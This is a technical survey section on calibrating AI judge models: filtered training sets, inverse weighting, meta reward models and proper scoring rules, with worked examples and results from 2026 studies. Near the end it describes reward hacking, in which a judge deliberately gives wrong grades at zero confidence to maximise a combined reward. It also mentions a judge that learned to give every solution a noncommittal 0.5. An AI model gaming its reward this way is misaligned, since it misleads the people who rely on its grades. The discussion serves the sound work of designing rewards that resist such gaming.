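Either correction can become unreliable when the data changes. According to *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), a fitted correction should hold on new data from the same distribution, and Badshah and colleagues attach a similar condition to the error guarantee of their selective judge. Refitting on a small sample of the new data can help. Agnihotri and Kapoor's correction, fitted on mathematics, left an ECE of 0.142 on programming answers, and refitting on 100 labelled programming answers lowered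 it to 0.090. They also propose refitting for the hard mathematics problems on which their evaluator became overconfident, but have not yet tried it.

### Why the labelled set must be unfiltered

The filtered training set can't be used to fit a calibration correction. Every judgment that passes the match filter is right, so the best-fitting confidence is 1.

The imaginary judge from earlier gave ten verdicts at confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and seven were right. Fitting to all ten gives a temperature of about 1.7, which lowers the confidences to 0.79, 0.69 and 0.56 and the ECE from 0.11 to 0.03. Fitting to only the seven right verdicts pushes the temperature towards zero. Even if the developer stops at 0.1, the lowest value that *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* allows, a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.98 and the others are practically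 1. Three of the ten verdicts are still wrong, so the ECE rises to about 0.30.

Recalibrating on a labelled set that has lost only its too-easy cases causes the opposite error. Take 1,000 cases on which a calibrated judge votes for A with probability 0.90, and remove each case where four sampled votes all match the label. About 310 of the 900 cases labelled A survive, along with all 100 labelled B. A is right in only 76% of the survivors, so recalibrating on them would lower a correct 0.90 to 0.76.

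The safe procedure is to set aside a random sample of labelled cases before any filtering, run the finished judge on them, and keep every verdict. These cases must also stay out of training, because a judge that has memorised their labels will look better than it is.

### Changing the training set

Keeping only one matching judgment per case reduces the extra weight that easy cases get. In the four-sample example, it lowers the learned confidence from 0.988 to 0.963, still above the correct value of 0.90. It also discards most of the matching critiques.

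A weighted loss avoids the waste. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) weights each correct sample by one over its case's pass rate, measured in the same batch of samples. A case with four correct samples out of four then has the same total weight as a case with one out of four. The method also works when another model generates the samples, as in most judge recipes.

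Cases with no match still drop out, so the predicted confidence is again 0.963. The weighting also makes training noisier, because when a case has a single match, all its weight falls on one critique, which may have reached the right verdict by luck. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that such weighting beat GRPO on every model and task tested, but the tests measured how often models solved problems, not their calibration.

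To remove the rest of the distortion, a developer can divide each surviving case's weight by its chance of surviving. At a pass rate of 0.1, at least one of four samples passes in 34% of cases, so each survivor gets a weight of 2.9. The survivors of the 100 cases with a surprising label then count as 100 cases again, and the judge learns a probability of 0.90.

In practice the developer has to estimate the pass rate. Most survivors at a true pass rate of 0.1 have one match in four samples, which suggests a pass rate of 0.25 and a weight of only 1.5. With weights estimated this way, the judge in the example learns 0.949, which removes less than a quarter of the error. Drawing more samples would improve the estimates but take more compute. Weighting can't help a case with no surviving judgment.

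In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) tested inverse weighting on real outputs selected for being correct. They gave 1,000 arithmetic tasks to the model GLM-5.3, then changed an intermediate value in each task and checked whether the model's answer changed correctly. The answer changed correctly on 50.7% of all tasks, but on 58.1% of the tasks the model had originally answered correctly. Weighting the latter tasks by the inverse of their estimated chance of being answered correctly removed only 23% to 34% of this gap.

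They estimated that chance from the number of operations in the task, which ignores other reasons a task can be hard. Developers of judges can instead measure each case's pass rate directly by sampling it repeatedly. The result is still a reason not to base the weights on a rough label such as "hard" or "mathematics".

Returning always-right cases to the training set addresses a different problem, which is that a small judge is too cautious when it can't tell clear cases from close ones. In the earlier example, where the correct confidence was 0.70, this raises the judge's learned confidence from 0.613 to 0.731.

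For a judge that can tell the cases apart, the same change makes calibration worse. Its confidence on the 0.90 cases goes from a correct 0.900 to 0.963, because the always-right cases return and the always-wrong ones do not. If hinted judgments brought back the always-wrong cases too, every case would contribute one judgment, and the formula predicts no distortion. However, more critiques would contain shortcuts, and the wrong labels that the match filter had removed would return. Con-J's recipe uses hints to keep both kinds of case, but Ye and colleagues tested it only for accuracy.

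Training on easy cases may also reduce accuracy. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that in one mathematical model of training, the best strategy is to keep only the hardest examples, a tiny fraction of the data. The theorem does not concern calibration, and a developer who follows it may have to correct the judge's confidence afterwards.

### Learning from rejected judgments

Liu and colleagues used rejected judgments in training a second model, the meta reward model, which predicts whether a judgment by DeepSeek-GRM is right.

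The meta reward model is based on Gemma-2-27B and was trained with binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. Its training data included both right and wrong judgments, some from the samples drawn without hints for rejection fine-tuning and some from DeepSeek-GRM itself. Including DeepSeek-GRM's own judgments matters because its mistakes may differ from those of the model that wrote its training data.

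When DeepSeek-GRM judges a case several times, the meta reward model scores each judgment, and only the higher-scoring half count in the vote. With eight samples, this raised average accuracy from 70.6 to 72.0. With 32 samples, voting with all the judgments gave 71.0, voting with the higher-scoring half gave 72.8, and using only the highest-scoring judgment gave 71.5. The meta reward model therefore learned something from the rejected judgments about which critiques are reliable.

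This result shows a gain in accuracy, not better calibration. Filtering the judgments may even make the vote share a worse measure of confidence. If eight judgments split five to three and the four that survive all favour the same answer, the vote share no longer shows the disagreement. The meta reward model's output could be a better measure, since it estimates the probability that a judgment is right, but Liu and colleagues don't report its calibration. Using it also requires running a second 27-billion-parameter model on every judgment.

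*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a similar model, called MetaRM, during training instead of afterwards. MetaRM reduces the judge's reward when the judge reaches the right verdict through flawed reasoning, which the match filter can't detect. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the version with MetaRM scored 0.5% to 3% higher on every benchmark.

### Training towards a distribution

The methods so far assume that each case has one correct verdict. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues instead train a judge to predict the share of people who would prefer answer B. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer, the target is 0.7 when that answer is B and 0.3 when it is A.

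They compare two versions with the same annotation budget. The supervised version uses 5,000 prompts with ten annotations each, and the judge learns to write the average as a number. The reinforcement learning version uses 50,000 prompts with one annotation each. In that version the judge states a probability *p* and gets the Brier reward:

$$\text{reward} = 1-(p-y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if the annotator preferred B and 0 otherwise. Single annotations are enough because the reward is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probability earns the most on average. If 70% of annotators prefer B, stating 0.7 earns an average of 0.79 and stating 0.99 earns 0.71. A logarithmic version of the reward penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

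The results below are for 1,000 held-out pairs. The last column for each model gives the share of pairs on which the verdict stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

| Method | Gemma ECE | Gemma Brier | Gemma stable | Qwen ECE | Qwen Brier | Qwen stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number after reasoning, untrained | 0.087 | 0.145 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.197 | 64% |
| Token probability, temperature-scaled | 0.083 | 0.122 | 80% | 0.153 | 0.165 | 65% |
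| Supervised training | 0.097 | 0.126 | 84% | 0.134 | 0.139 | 83% |
| Brier reward | 0.088 | 0.095 | 89% | 0.102 | 0.110 | 90% |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.114 | 0.117 | 88% | 0.147 | 0.147 | 87% |

For Qwen, the Brier reward was best on every measure. For Gemma, it produced no lower an ECE than asking the untrained model to reason first, and temperature scaling did slightly better. The reward greatly improved Gemma's Brier score by improving its verdicts, which agreed with the majority label 87% of the time, up from 79%. A developer who only wants a lower ECE may not need to retrain the judge.

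The gain in stability across answer orders is clearer. When a judge sees the same pair in both orders, its two probabilities that the second answer is better should add up to 1, so Li and colleagues measured how far the sum was from 1. The average gap for Qwen fell from 0.339 with raw token probabilities to 0.096 with the Brier reward. Some of this improvement probably came from the training data, which included every pair in both orders.

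Reinforcement learning did better than supervised training, but it also had ten times as many distinct prompts, which Li and colleagues think explains the advantage. One supervised variant was also trained on critiques that the teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote after seeing the averaged probability. This is hinted sampling with a probability as the hint instead of a winner. This variant lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.134 to 0.110 but raised Gemma's from 0.097 to 0.111.

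Gemini labeled the training and test data while playing randomly chosen personas, so the ECE measures agreement with simulated annotators rather than people. On a separate test set with three human annotations per pair, the Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73% of the time, but that test did not measure calibration. The study shows that a judge can learn graded confidence, but it included no judge trained on match-filtered judgments, so it does not show how much that filtering distorts confidence.

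### Proper scoring rules in 2026

Several 2026 systems use proper scoring rules to train decision models, which choose between options without writing a critique. One method samples an option *a* and gives a reward of *c* − *p*, where *c* is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the probability the model gave it. The expected gradient is

$$\sum_a p_a\,(c_a-p_a)\,\nabla\log p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla\sum_a (c_a-p_a)^2$$

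so training follows half the gradient of the Brier score. Subtracting *p* removes the incentive to put all the probability on the likelier option.

In *SanSi*, this reward gave a lower ECE than supervised training with each of three random seeds (0.093 vs. 0.099, 0.071 vs. 0.100, and 0.064 vs. 0.079), with almost the same accuracy. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that when the label is known, training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum without the noise of sampling. A judge that gives only a verdict can be trained this way, but one that writes a critique first has to sample the critique, which makes reinforcement learning harder to avoid.

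Among judges that write critiques, the closest 2026 examples use scoring rules that are only partly proper. The judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* outputs a confidence and is trained with a log-sigmoid loss, which on its own is a proper logarithmic score. But its developers also lower the confidence of long answers to discourage length, so the confidence is no longer just the chance that an answer wins.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* combines penalties on the judge's scores with 4 points for a correct ranking, but neither trains the judge to estimate a probability. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes what appears to be the same judge, trained on 262,834 examples that include each pair in both orders, and reports 88.3% accuracy on a subset of JudgeBench.

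*$V_1$* (2026) moves further from a proper scoring rule. Its judge scores solutions from 0 to 1 and earns a reward only when the score is within 0.2 of the truth, which is 0 or 1. The developers added this threshold because the judge had learned to give every solution a safe 0.5. But the threshold also removes the reward for moderate scores that are well calibrated. If a solution has a 70% chance of being right, a score of 0.7 never earns a reward, while 0.8 earns one 70% of the time.

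Combining a scoring rule with a reward for correctness can also encourage a judge to give wrong grades on purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains this problem for models that state a confidence with their answer. Suppose a judge grades from 1 to 10 and its best grade has a 20% chance of being right. With a logarithmic penalty, giving that grade with 20% confidence earns an average of 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, while giving an obviously wrong grade with zero confidence earns 0. With a Brier penalty, the honest grade earns 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, which beats the 0 for the wrong grade. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found this kind of reward hacking on practical datasets, but in question-answering models, not judges. A pairwise judge is less prone to it. If A has a 70% chance of being the right choice, choosing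 A with confidence 0.7 and choosing B with confidence 0.3 incur the same expected penalty, so the reward for correctness favours A.

Studies differ on whether the Brier or the logarithmic rule produces better calibration. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five proper scoring rules for training models to predict real-world events. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and AUROC, but the log-trained model had the lowest calibration error. Li and colleagues found that the Brier reward gave their judges better ECE and Brier scores than the logarithmic reward, whose heavy penalties they blame for unstable training.

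A proper scoring rule can also fail if the model starts out too confident. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a model that wrote long factual answers gave most of its claims a confidence near 1 throughout training. Its calibration reward therefore rose and fell with the share of correct claims, so the model could raise the reward by making fewer mistakes, and training put little pressure on it to state lower confidence. A judge that is almost always certain after rejection fine-tuning could have the same problem. Supervised training on a range of confidences before reinforcement learning would give the scoring rule varied confidences to compare, as CalibSFT did for mathematics answers.
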